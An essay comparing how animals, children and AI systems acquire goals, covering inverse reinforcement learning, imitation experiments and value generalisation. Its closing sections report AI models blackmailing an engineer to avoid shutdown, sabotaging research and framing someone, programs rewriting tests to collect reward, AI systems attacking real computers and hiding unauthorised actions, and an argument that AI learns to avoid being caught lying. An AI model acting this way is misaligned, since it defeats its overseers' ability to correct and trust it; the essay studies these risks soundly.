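The formula is incomplete, because neither the sugar lever nor the lever that predicted nothing became more attractive. The boost from κ must somehow apply only to cues for salt, and this selectivity is what most needs explaining.

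Sodium loss also changes the brain's response to the taste of salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when normal rats tasted a salty solution, activity in their dopamine neurons fell below its usual level. After the rats had lost sodium, the same neurons responded more strongly to salt than they had to sugar. The simplest interpretation is an innate reward function with two inputs, taste and sodium level, much like the one for thirst. The lever's value then followed the innate reward without new learning, which supports the innate view.

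When the rats' sodium returned to normal, their attraction to the lever partly reversed, although they had not tasted the strong solution again. If a day of attraction had turned the lever into a lasting reward, the attraction should not have reversed. The reversal was only partial, perhaps because the rats had also received some salt after the lever on the day they needed it and had stored part of its new value.

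Generalising from salt to human goals is risky. Wild animals often run short of sodium, so natural selection would have favoured rats that were prepared for a shortage. No bodily state suddenly makes chess or honesty worthless the way a full stomach makes food worthless, so the brain may have no built-in way to revise the value of such goals.

### An experiment that could decide

Burke and colleagues tested their rats for three half-hour sessions. To distinguish a cacher from a collector, someone would have to continue for weeks or months and then check whether the cue could still teach the rat anything new. The experiment might go as follows:

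1. Pair a light with food, briefly for some rats and for months, starting early in life, for others.
2. Make the food repellent, and confirm that the rats refuse it when they meet it again.
3. Let the rats work for the light in several different cages until they have seen it thousands of times without food. Let other rats work for a light that never predicted food, since rats may enjoy a change of lighting.
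4. Take away the lever and offer a chain that produces the same light when the rat pulls it.

Even if a cacher learns slowly, its effort should fall in every cage until it works no harder than the rats whose light never predicted food. A collector's effort should level off above that point. The chain is meant to rule out habit, because a rat that presses the lever only out of habit has no reason to learn to pull a chain, while a collector should learn it readily.

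Since ordinary conditioned reinforcers extinguish, most of the briefly trained rats would probably be cachers. The result after long or early training is much harder to guess. Extended training makes familiar actions less sensitive to devaluation, but Rigoli notes that nobody has tested whether it does the same for conditioned reinforcement. If even the rats with the longest training lost interest in the light, the case for acquired rewards would have to rest on something that rats lack, such as language or human social life.

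Researchers studying people would have to rely on changes that happen anyway, such as emigration, retirement or the death of a parent. They could follow the same people for years and see which of their goals survived after the original reasons had gone. It would be especially useful to know whether people found new ways to pursue an old goal. Suppose the chess player is now forty, stopped improving long ago, and has lost her father. If she stops playing when her club closes, she may have been going out of habit. If she spends the next month looking for new opponents, habit is a poor explanation, though she may only be looking for company.

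## Do people take on the goals they infer in others?

Perhaps the chess player's father never praised her for playing, but she watched him at the board every Sunday, worked out that he loved the game, and came to love it herself. Of the ways to acquire a goal, this is the closest to what people mean when they say that children learn values by IRL. She has to infer her father's goal from what he does and then adopt it, and she could do the first without the second.

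### Inferring a goal

One way to model the inference is to run planning backwards. The daughter considers each goal her father might have, works out what he would do if he had it, and compares that with what he does. Suppose she starts out thinking he is equally likely to want to play chess or read the newspaper. He then gets up, walks past the newspaper and opens the cupboard where he keeps the chess set. She would expect him to do this 90% of the time if he wanted to play chess and 5% of the time if he wanted the newspaper. By Bayes' rule, the odds that he wants to play move from 1:1 to 0.9:0.05, or 18:1, so she can be about 95% sure. Like IRL, this model assumes that he acts sensibly. If he often forgets where he keeps things, she learns less from what he does.

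In 2009 the cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed that a model of goal inference could accurately predict people's judgements, and in 2019 Jara-Ettinger argued that theory of mind can be understood as IRL. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (2017), Collette, Pauli and colleagues cite evidence that by the age of three, children use what they infer about other people's preferences to guide their own decisions.

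Collette and colleagues studied the process in 43 adults in a brain scanner. Each participant ranked ten foods, and the researchers picked one the participant liked, one in the middle and one near the bottom. The participant then learned the tastes of two players, one with similar preferences and one with different ones. Both players were computer programs, but the participants believed they were real people.

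Next, the participant watched each player repeatedly choose between two slot machines from a set of three. Every machine gave out all three foods, in different proportions, and the participant never saw which food came out. On a third of the trials the participant chose a machine, knowing that one of these choices would decide what he or she had to eat at the end.

Suppose the dissimilar player loves raisins, which the participant can't stand, and keeps choosing the red machine. A participant who copied the player would end up with raisins, while one who inferred that the red machine must be full of raisins would avoid it. Participants picked their own best machine about as often after watching the dissimilar player as after watching the similar one, but they made more mistakes with the other two machines and performed slightly worse overall. The difference in overall performance rests on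 a one-tailed test, which the reviewers of Collette and colleagues' paper questioned.

The researchers compared several models of participants' choices. An imitation model learned only which machines the player tended to pick. They let this model reverse the player's preferences, because pure copying would fail completely with the dissimilar player. A model that inferred what the machines contained still fitted better for almost every participant.

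The scans showed that participants were using the player's values while they watched. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the front of the brain, rose with how much the player valued the chosen machine, and this happened with both players. If the activity had reflected the participants' own tastes, it would have fallen when the dissimilar player chose a machine that he liked and they did not. The researchers found no region that followed the participants' own tastes during observation. When participants chose for themselves, an area further forward tracked how much they valued the machines, at least after they had watched the dissimilar player.

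This is good evidence that people can infer what others are after without wanting it themselves. But the participants already knew the players' tastes and had to infer what the machines contained. The equivalent in the token world would be knowing that the animal wants food and inferring from its behaviour that tokens lead to food. Collette and colleagues therefore call it "a variation of inverse reinforcement learning". The participants also had a strong reason to stick to their own tastes, because they were going to eat the result. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people never adopt the goals they infer.

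### Attacking a doll

The best-known experiments on imitation are Albert Bandura's, in which children watched someone attack a doll. Rigoli distinguishes two versions. In one, the children saw a film in which the attacker was then rewarded or punished. Compared with children who saw no film, those who saw the attacker rewarded later attacked the doll more, and those who saw the attacker punished attacked it less. Rigoli interprets this as the children having learned what attacking a doll leads to, which is knowledge about means and requires no new goal.

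In the other version, nothing happened to the attacker afterwards, but children who had watched the attack were still more aggressive towards the doll than children who had not. Psychologists have two standard explanations for this kind of imitation. The first is automatic copying, in which seeing a movement triggers the same movement, as when two people in conversation fall into the same posture. But people often use a different movement to achieve the same goal as the person they are imitating, which automatic copying can't explain. The second is that people imitate to bond with someone, to show that they belong to a group, or to display a skill. Rigoli thinks this explanation is weak when the imitator has no audience, as he believes was the case in Bandura's test.

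He therefore suggests a third possibility, which he calls imitative incentive learning, in which the children inferred that the attacker wanted to damage the doll and came to want this too.

The doll experiments don't establish that children take on the goals they infer in others. A child who already enjoys hitting things may see somebody hit a doll without getting into trouble and conclude that hitting it is allowed. Children may also have social motives when nobody is watching. For example, a girl who practises her friend's dance alone in her bedroom may be preparing to show it to others at school. The children in the experiments also had the same toy and could repeat the same actions, so we can't tell whether they wanted to damage the doll or to copy what they had seen. Offering them an unfamiliar way to damage the doll would have been more informative.

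Studies of "goal contagion" seem more relevant, since they concern goals rather than movements. In an experiment by Aarts and colleagues that Rigoli describes, some participants read about a person trying to earn money and others read about something else. Those who read about the money-seeker then pursued money harder, but only if they already cared about money. The story may have reminded them of a goal they had, and it didn't give that goal to people who lacked it. A meta-analysis by Brohmer and colleagues concluded that the evidence for goal contagion itself is still inconclusive.

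### Imitating because one wants to

Byrnes holds that people imitate others because they want to, even if they don't realise it, and that such wants ultimately come from innate reward. In his first kind of example, someone who wants an apple sees a friend take one from a cupboard and looks in the same cupboard. She has learned a way to get something she already wanted. In the second kind, the popular children at a school take up skateboarding, and a classmate who admires them begins to find it attractive. Here an innate social drive produces a new desire, much as hunger does.

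The second case resembles imitative incentive learning, since the classmate wants to skate before skating has brought him any reward. The two accounts could be distinguished if he later stopped admiring the skaters. Skateboarding should then lose its appeal if he was drawn to it only because he admired them, but not if he had adopted their goal.

In an online discussion, a reader challenged Byrnes's claim with the example of object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. Infants usually show it at around 8 to 12 months, and they don't seem to learn it for a reward. The reader drew on the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's idea of "cognitive gadgets" to suggest that infants absorb it from a culture in which everyone takes it for granted. Children might absorb kindness in the same way, without any reward.

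Byrnes replied that no child has grown up among adults who treat objects as temporary, so it is hard to see what evidence could show that culture is responsible for the belief that objects persist. He pointed to a study in which chicks behaved as if hidden objects persisted, although they had never met another animal. He also argued that kindness can't be a default assumption, because people in every culture know that they could be unkind. The reader conceded the general point but still thought that culture might shape people's social drives.

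Byrnes has the stronger argument. Object permanence is a belief, and a brain can correct its beliefs by checking predictions against what happens, whether or not it wants anything. Knowing how kind people behave is also a belief, but wanting to behave like them is a desire. The reader's remaining suggestion, an innate drive to be like the people one admires, is harder to dismiss because culture would determine what those people are like.

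### Catching someone's impatience

Suppose a person can have £10 today or £20 in 30 days. In a common model, the present value of a delayed amount is

present value = amount / (1 + k × days of delay)

where k is the person's discount rate. With k at 0.02, the £20 is worth 20/1.6 = £12.50 today, so the person waits. With k at 0.05, it is worth 20/2.5 = £8, and the person takes the £10.

In *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability*, Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues (2015) asked 27 people to make choices of this kind for themselves and then for a partner, a program with preferences very different from their own. After each choice for the partner, the participants learned what the partner had chosen. When they chose for themselves again, their discount rates had moved towards the partner's.

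This could be because people adopt the goals they infer in their partner, but Rigoli points out that the feedback might work like praise. Someone who chooses impatiently for an impatient partner learns that she was right, and this could reward impatience itself.

Two results from Garvert and colleagues weaken that explanation. Discount rates also shifted when participants believed they were choosing for a computer, whose approval presumably matters less. The rates did not shift in a control task with the same offers and responses, where each offer appeared as a dot on a graph and participants learned from feedback which side of an invisible line it fell on. If feedback had merely reinforced particular responses, this task should have changed their preferences too. Garvert and colleagues conclude that the shift requires people to simulate someone else's preferences.

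Even so, it is doubtful that the participants took on a new goal. They wanted money both before and after the experiment. The experiment changed how much a delay mattered to them, and in the standard model of reinforcement learning the discount factor is separate from the reward function. In a version with brain scans, participants learned about one partner beforehand and a second partner in the scanner. Their estimate of the first partner's discount rate then moved towards the second partner's, by an amount comparable to the change in their own. Adopting the second partner's goals would have given them no reason to revise their estimate of the first partner.

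Garvert and colleagues explain the shift by proposing that the medial prefrontal cortex uses overlapping groups of neurons to compute values for different people, so learning about one person alters the values computed for others. On this account, the shift is more like interference between two estimates than a decision to want what the partner wants.

A later study, *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence* (Su, Garvert and colleagues, 2025), suggests that accurate inference and social influence are at least partly separate. Su and colleagues gave a similar task to 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, 17 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 71 with no brain damage. The people with medial prefrontal damage predicted an impulsive partner's choices with 79% accuracy and a patient partner's with 80%, compared with 81%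 and 85% for those with no damage. But their own preferences moved further towards the impulsive partner's than those of the people with no damage. They should have moved less if influence simply followed from accurate inference.

Su and colleagues traced the extra influence to damage in the dorsomedial part, where Collette and colleagues found signals for other people's values. This region may normally help keep those values separate from one's own, though neither experiment tested this directly.

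### Watching without feedback

In an experiment by Najar and colleagues, as Rigoli describes it, participants repeatedly chose between two symbols, each with a certain probability of winning money. On some trials, they watched another person choose between the same symbols but did not see whether that person won. Participants later became more likely to choose the symbols they had seen the other person choose, as would be expected if being chosen made a symbol more valuable in itself.

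But the symbols stood for money throughout, so participants may have taken the other person's choice as a hint about which symbol paid better. A tourist who picks the restaurant full of local people has learned something about the food, but her idea of a good dinner may not have changed.

An older experiment has the same weakness. Some children received a visual cue followed by a reward, while others only watched this happen to their peers. Both groups were later more willing than a control group to do something that produced only the cue. The observers might have valued the cue in itself or expected a reward to follow. The experimenters could have tested this by making the reward worthless, but they did not.

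### The plastic discs

Rigoli considers experiments with small plastic discs the most compelling evidence for imitative incentive learning. In *The Emergence of Conditioned Reinforcement from Observation*, Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008) worked with six children aged 3 to 5. They first checked that the discs (or, for one child, a piece of string) didn't already work as rewards. On familiar tasks, the children answered correctly when correct answers earned food but not when they earned discs, and discs didn't help them learn new tasks either.

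Each child then worked on a task beside another child. A partition hid the other child's work but not the discs that child received. The child under study got no discs, however well she did. This continued until she repeatedly asked for discs or tried to take them from the other child. The researchers then repeated the original tests. All six children now worked for discs, and discs also helped them learn.

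Rigoli argues that this isolates imitative incentive learning because the observers performed no action during the observation phase, so nothing could have rewarded or punished them, and because the discs never came with anything else the observers wanted.

His first reason is mistaken. The children worked throughout the observation phase and repeatedly saw someone else receive a disc while they received nothing. Researchers who use the method now call it "conditioning-by-denial". A child might come to want a disc because she is missing out, or because she thinks it unfair that only the other child gets any. The disc would then be a means of getting equal treatment.

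His second reason is also weaker than it looks. The children saw discs go to somebody who was doing a task, so they may have taken a disc to mean "well done" and then worked for discs as a sign of approval or success. The observation phase also continued until the children were asking for discs or grabbing them. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can make children want discs, but it gives little evidence of how readily they pick up a goal just by watching.

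Later studies tested which part of the procedure matters. In *Peer presence and the emergence of conditioned reinforcement from observation*, the researchers put strings or toothpicks in a cup in front of an empty chair and didn't let the three preschoolers have any. This had no effect, but all three came to work for the objects when another child was present. Singer-Dudek, Chang and Longano replaced the other child with an adult, and again the procedure worked for their three participants only with a peer.

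Denial alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough. But in both studies, the condition that worked came second, after the children had spent several sessions going without, so the earlier denial may have contributed. It is also unclear why a peer matters. Children might adopt goals more readily from people like themselves, as Rigoli and Lennon's serf does. They might also mind missing out more when another child benefits.

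A more basic problem with using the discs as evidence about IRL is that the partition hid the other child's behaviour, so the observer saw only the outcome and had no actions from which to infer a goal. IRL infers hidden rewards from visible behaviour. The experiments may show that children acquire wants from one another, but not that they do it by inferring goals from behaviour.

### Giving an AI agent the inferred goal

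In their cooking-game study, Oliveira and colleagues used IRL to infer the players' goals and then made an agent adopt them. They cut the first round of the game into 2,958 short recordings. Each began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in their own pot or left it for the other cook. Only 476 recordings (16%) ended with the onion left for the other cook.

The reward function was a small neural network whose input was 18 numbers describing the kitchen, such as the player's distance from the stove and whether the other cook was holding an onion. The researchers fitted it to each group in a loop:

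1. Start with a network that assigns arbitrary rewards.
2. Use reinforcement learning to train an agent on those rewards.
3. Compare how often the agent ends up in each situation with how often the human players did.
4. Adjust the network so that situations the players reached more often than the agent bring more reward, then train a new agent.

For the donation task, the researchers reduced each reward function to two numbers, the value of having some money oneself and the value of the other player having some. The first was 1 in both functions. The second was 0.27 in the function from the Latino group and 0.08 in the one from the White group. An agent also received a penalty of 1 whenever its own balance fell to zero.

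Suppose the agent has 5 units and the other player has none. Leaving aside expenses and later steps, giving away one unit raises the first agent's reward from 1 to 1.27 and the second's from 1 to 1.08. If the first agent has only one unit left, giving it away reduces its reward from 1 to −0.73 (0.27 − 1). This helps explain why the agents tended to donate when they were well off and the other player had run out.

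The researchers also had to decide how to transfer the goal from one individual to another. Suppose a girl infers that her grandfather wants a cup of tea. If she adopts his goal, she might want tea for herself, which would be imitative incentive learning, or she might want him to have some, which would be a wish to help. A child has to resolve this ambiguity herself, but Oliveira and colleagues avoided it for their agent by describing the game from the player's point of view and putting the agent in the same position as the human players, so that "other cook" meant the same for both.

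The method also provides no basis for adopting some goals and rejecting others. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could learn a community's prejudices as well as its generosity, and they suggest adding filters. The children in the disc studies were more selective, at least about whom they learned from.

It is also unclear whose values the agents learned. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and Oliveira and colleagues note that gender may have influenced how people played. Players received a flat fee, so they lost points but no money by sharing. The researchers suggest checking whether people from the two groups differ in the donation task as the agents did. That would test whether the agents inferred the groups' values correctly, but not whether people adopt the values they infer in others.

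### An experiment that would isolate adoption

Rigoli sketches the core of a suitable test. An observer watches someone press a lever to get a light, and later has a chance to get the same light by pulling a chain. Since the action is new, automatic copying can't explain why the observer would pull it. The test needs several controls to exclude the other explanations, and with young children it might go as follows:

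1. Check that the child will work no harder for a blue light than for a green one.
2. Let her watch another child, Ana, get the blue light in several different ways and pass up easier chances to get the green one. The observer has no task of her own, and nobody refuses her anything.
3. Show a comparison group both lights equally often, but on a timer, while Ana sits nearby and reads.
4. Ask each child which light Ana will try to get next, to find out whether she has inferred the goal.
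5. Leave the child alone with two cords, one for each light. For half of the children, continue over many sessions in which nothing follows either light.
6. Let the other half see that Ana has lost interest in the blue light and now goes for the green one, then offer them the cords again.

The explanations make different predictions:

| Why the child imitates | First try with the cords | After many sessions with no further reward | After Ana switches to green |
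|---|---|---|---|
| She copies movements | No preference | No preference | No preference |
| She thinks the blue light leads to something good | Blue | Preference fades | Preference weakens or reverses |
| She wants to be like Ana | Blue | Blue, while she still likes Ana | Green |
| She has adopted the goal | Blue | Blue | Blue |

The long test in step 5 serves the same purpose as in the proposed experiment with rats, because a child with an out-of-date stored value would also prefer blue at first. Step 6 is the social equivalent of making the food worthless. It removes Ana's reason for wanting the light and shows whether the observer's own desire depended on that reason.

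Children who correctly predict Ana's next choice in step 4 but pull both cords equally often would be as informative as children who adopt her goal. Like the adults watching the slot machines, they would have worked out what someone else wanted without coming to want it themselves.

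## What the comparison implies for generalisation in machine learning

People come to care about honesty, chess and their friends without studying expert demonstrations. Whether this implies that machines could also acquire good values from experience and a simple reward depends on what people start with.

If reward is innate, evolution produced a specification of human values. An engineer who doesn't use demonstrations still has to write a reward function, but can't test candidates over millions of years of animal lives. If people acquire new rewards during life, feedback and language help specify their values, as the caregiver did in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulation. A machine would then need a comparable upbringing and a disposition to learn from it. If reward only shapes values, as in shard theory, the training history matters most, and two machines with the same reward function could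 end up with different values because they received early rewards for different behaviour. If people have no single reward function, engineers have no definite human reward function to copy.

### Human cases and machine methods

Engineers have several ways to give a machine a goal, and most of them resemble something that people may do.

| Human case | Machine method | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
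| Innate reward, such as sweetness | A programmed or checkable reward, such as points for code that passes its tests | The rule |
| Reward learned from praise | A reward model trained on feedback | Judgements of what the machine did |
| Inferring someone's goal and adopting it | IRL, then training on the inferred reward | Demonstrations and a model of the environment |
| No close equivalent, according to Byrnes | Imitation in language-model pretraining | Text |

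A checkable reward is cheap and exact, but a program can sometimes collect it by replacing the tests with one that always passes. A reward model spares the engineer from writing the rule. In the preference-based methods that Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set beside IRL, the training data are comparisons between pairs of attempts. A standard model takes the probability that someone prefers attempt A to attempt B to be

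1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If people choose A over B 88% of the time, A's reward must be about 2 higher than B's. Training adjusts the reward function R until it fits many such choices. Nobody has to demonstrate the task, which helps when people can recognise good work that they couldn't produce. For example, most people can say which of two somersaults was better.

A modern language model usually goes through more than one of these stages. Its developers first train it to predict text, then train it on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning. Its behaviour is therefore poor evidence about any single row of the table.

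### When a reward transfers and a policy does not

Suppose three robots learn from an animal that always turns left at a junction, picks up a token and then receives food. One copies the policy, "turn left". IRL gives the second a reward for food and the third a reward for tokens, since either would explain what the animal did. The second and third can plan a route once they know a building's layout. All three behave identically in the original building, but they behave differently when something changes.

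| What changes | Copies "turn left" | Rewarded for food | Rewarded for tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Token, then food | Token, then food | Token, then food |
| Tokens move to the right | Nothing | Token, then food | Token, then food |
| Tokens lead nowhere, and food is straight ahead | Token only | Food | Token only |
| Both changes | Nothing | Food | Token only |

A learned reward function can work where a copied policy fails because it specifies what is worth reaching, which doesn't change when the token is moved. A policy lists what to do in each place, so moving the token makes an entry wrong.

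A wrong reward transfers as well as a correct one, and its errors transfer with it. An engineer would soon notice the first robot's failure, because it turns left and finds nothing. The third robot's failure is harder to notice, because it plans around obstacles and reliably finds its tokens. The better it plans, the more tokens it collects instead of food.

Even a correct reward is useful only if the learner can recognise rewarding things in the new setting and find a way to reach them. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner needed thousands more practice episodes when it moved to harder grids, and in the cooking-game study the researchers had to specify by hand how onions translated into money. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method makes part of the transfer easier by separately learning how well each outcome serves a given value and how much weight each person gives that value. A system that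 has learned what makes a road safe or fast could then serve a new driver by learning only how much weight she gives to safety and speed.

But the weights can be ambiguous too. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated drivers choosing routes and found that correlations between values complicated the task. If the fast roads in a city are also the comfortable ones, a driver's choices don't show whether she cares about speed or comfort, and the system may wrongly predict whether she would take a fast road full of potholes.

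### Values that nobody has demonstrated

A machine that infers values from behaviour also has to predict how people would feel about things they have never had a chance to react to. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalisation problem. He would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never run away from one, so his behaviour contains no evidence of this preference. Statistical methods can sometimes infer such preferences from data on similar cases, as when Spotify predicts that a listener will enjoy a band she has never heard. But there are no such data for a new technology or an unprecedented catastrophe.

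De Font-Reaulx's solution is to infer values from other values. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the cousin presumably cares about his health and knows what scorpions do. A program that had wrongly inferred that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding would expect her to go on wanting it even after she learned that she was immune to flu. On de Font-Reaulx's formula, the vaccination's value would drop from 6 to 0, because it would no longer lower her risk. His approach would also predict, without further observations, that before learning that she was immune, Miriam would have avoided a colleague with flu.

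He concludes that human values are far more predictable than AI researchers usually assume. That seems right for things people value as a means to something else, but a thing someone values for its own sake does not follow from their other values. A machine that knew a woman likes company and success could not infer that she would play chess without either. The more rewards people acquire during life, the more a machine has to observe or ask about.

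The inference also depends on people's beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who smokes only because he thinks it has almost no effect on his health. He leaves open whether an AI system should help the man smoke or serve the preferences he would have if he knew the risks.

### Learning from someone who is still learning

IRL usually assumes the demonstrator already acts well, but machines often have to learn from people who are still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two models of such a learner to prove how much a predictor can infer.

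In the first model, the learner's average shortfall from the best choice approaches zero over time, and a very simple predictor can find her favourite option by taking her last choice as her favourite. If her total shortfall after T choices is never more than f(T), and no single choice falls short by more than 1, then following the predictions gives a total shortfall of at most 1 + f(T). If f(T) is 2√T, for example, this bound is 21 after 100 films, or 0.21 per film. After 10,000 films it is 201, or about 0.02 per film.

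This predictor has more or less copied the viewer's policy, and it has the same weakness. If her film service drops thrillers, predicting her choices requires knowing what she likes next best, and no method is guaranteed to learn that. For any method, there is a learner of this kind for whom the total error in the estimated rewards grows in proportion to the number of choices. For example, a viewer who settles on thrillers straight away behaves the same whether she likes comedies almost as much or can't stand them.

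The second model gives the predictor more information, because the learner keeps making some inferior choices. She picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is her current estimate of its reward and β (beta) measures how consistently she picks what she thinks is best. Her estimates also have to approach the true rewards quickly enough. Suppose β is 1 and she has watched thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%. Thrillers are then worth ln(60/30), or 0.69, more to her than comedies, and ln(60/10), or 1.79, more than westerns. Choices from before she knew her own taste distort these numbers, but their share of the total shrinks over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved guarantees for a predictor that uses such averages.

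Two limits make the positive result less useful for transfer. The predictor needs the value of β, which nobody knows for a real person. When one choice leads to another, the predictor estimates the value of each action rather than the reward behind it, so its estimates still don't show whether the animal wants the token or the food.

### Turning observations into behaviour

Language models pick up a great deal of human behaviour from text without anyone inferring a reward function. When the next letter in a training document is "a", pretraining makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. Predicting and acting are the same operation for the model, so what people wrote directly changes what it does. Byrnes argues that brains can't learn this way, because a prediction of what somebody will say concerns sounds, whereas speaking takes commands to the muscles of the larynx. Nothing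 automatically converts the prediction into those commands, so Byrnes thinks that people imitate others only when they want to.

Byrnes gives the example of Ahmed, who stands in a queue and gets an ice cream. An observer learns what the queue is for and what Ahmed wants. This knowledge gives her no reason to join the queue unless she already likes ice cream or, like most people, has an innate wish to fit in. Byrnes expects that a powerful AI agent trained mainly by reinforcement learning would understand people as well as this observer does, but without the wish to fit in.

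In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that only two methods are known to produce impressive achievements. The first is imitating skilled people, which also leads a system to pick up their restraint. The second is searching for whatever actions bring about a desired outcome, which he calls consequentialism and considers ruthless by default. If a programmer penalises lying, for example, the system is penalised only when somebody notices the lie, so it learns to avoid getting caught. Byrnes thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, but he expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to need consequentialism, whether it develops from language models or from something else.

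One reader of the essay objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language-model training, which weakens the claim that the models' abilities come from imitation. Another doubted that people learn only by imitating others or pursuing goals, since they also learn from observations that surprise them. The same reader suggested that developers could keep training a model's character for as long as the model keeps learning, and that a model with decent values might interpret new experiences in light of those values, as people do.

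Byrnes replied by asking us to imagine millions of language models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and told to invent new sciences, as humanity did. They would need some standard for deciding which new ideas to keep. He thinks this standard would amount to an objective, and that the influence of human text would dwindle as the models learned more from their own results.

His distinction between predicting and acting is convincing and a good reason not to treat pretraining as a model of childhood. The sealed box argument is less convincing when applied to developers who can open the box. If they added character training in every round, its share of the training would not shrink. The objective might still override it whenever the two conflicted, which experiments on current models can begin to test.

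### How trained values generalise in current models

Anthropic's researchers had found that its Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of extra training on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it then chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

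| Extra training | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% or less |

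The advice examples were the least like the test, since the AI in them only talks to a person who has to make the decision. They still worked as well as 28 times as much text about situations close to the test, and the model trained on them also did best on a broader automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and without that step the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

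Training on good behaviour without reasons generalised badly even to very similar dilemmas, much as a copied policy would. Training that included reasons generalised further, as we would expect if the model had learned something about what matters. But Kutasov and colleagues measured what the models did and said, and a habit of reasoning aloud about ethics could produce the same results without changing what the model pursues.

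Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, few of which resembled the test. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. That counts against the idea that reinforcement learning soon erases everything a model absorbed from text. However, the later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

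OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less favourable result. The researchers took a model about the size of OpenAI's older o4-mini and trained copies of it on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well or about AIs that behave badly. They then trained all the copies with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar tasks, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies differed as expected. In more realistic conversations, the two kinds of document had similar effects on most tests, and both left the model behaving at least as well as a copy that had seen neither. On tests where the model acted as an agent, all three copies had similar average scores.

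The two studies differ in their documents, models and later training, so they don't directly contradict each other. Their results could be reconciled if documents give a model a tendency that later training may or may not reinforce. Consistent with this, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications of good behaviour, then fine-tuned them identically, and found that the models ended up with different values. This supports the view that the effect of training depends on what a model was trained on before.

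Values can also depend on context in ways that would be strange in a person. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a story was not named Claude. Kutasov and colleagues found that even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

Anthropic's assessment has since become more cautious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. Current methods can make values generalise well beyond the training examples, but developers can't yet rely on this happening.

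### Thirty hours at the wheel

People also seem to generalise from much less experience than machines do. Byrnes contrasts a learner driver, who needs about 30 hours of practice, with self-driving cars, which by his rough figures took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. The difference might arise because evolution gave people unusually good rewards to learn from.

One reader objected that the learner drives on roads that people have spent a century redesigning for drivers like her. Many early motorists, though experienced adults, did things that would make a modern self-driving team rework its system. A second reader, Ethan Miller, agreed and argued that reward functions don't seem to be the main reason for the gap. The learner also starts with evolved systems for seeing and moving, and with years of everyday experience. Miller points out that a blind person couldn't learn to drive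 safely on today's roads, and that an immigrant who speaks neither English nor Welsh can't pass the British theory test, though neither has a worse reward function.

Byrnes answered that he doesn't attribute the difference to reward functions either. He thinks even a simple reward function would be enough to produce an extremely capable system, though not one with good values.

Miller is probably right about the 30 hours, but reward may have influenced the years before them. A child who finds it rewarding to throw, chase and climb learns how objects move long before she sits in a car. In the simulations by Singh and colleagues, a reward for variety raised the number of worms eaten from about one to 409. So prior experience and reward are hard to separate in people, because rewards help determine what experience they get. In machines, a researcher could give several learners the same prior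 experience and change only their rewards.

Learning quickly is also different from having good values. A reward function might do little to help someone learn to steer faster, but have a large effect on whether she cares about pedestrians.

### How many reward functions would work?

Byrnes guesses that the innate human reward function would fit into dozens or hundreds of lines of simplified computer code, while an adult's preferences contain at least millions of bits of information. Some optimists agree and find this encouraging. If evolution, which has no foresight, found a simple rule that leads to kindness and fairness, then many other simple rules might lead to them too. Engineers also control a machine's experience far more completely than parents control a child's.

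Byrnes replies with the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program learned highly complicated judgements about positions from this simple reward. Swapping the two numbers, however, would produce a program that is very good at losing. So even if one simple reward function leads to complicated results, other simple reward functions may not lead to similar ones.

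The example shows that simplicity isn't enough, but reversing a reward is the largest change one could make to it. The optimists' argument depends on what smaller changes do, and the evidence from people is mixed. People's innate drives vary, and most people still grow up caring about somebody. But some psychopaths, who on Byrnes's account may lack an ordinary social drive, grow up in the same societies and understand other people well without caring about them.

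Optimists can also point out that judging an outcome is usually easier than achieving it. Millidge has argued that reward models are often small additions to much larger systems, and that language models already judge ethical questions about as well as people do. This makes it more plausible that a machine could accurately judge what people value. Engineers would still have to connect that judgement to what the machine pursues, because being able to judge would not make the machine act accordingly.

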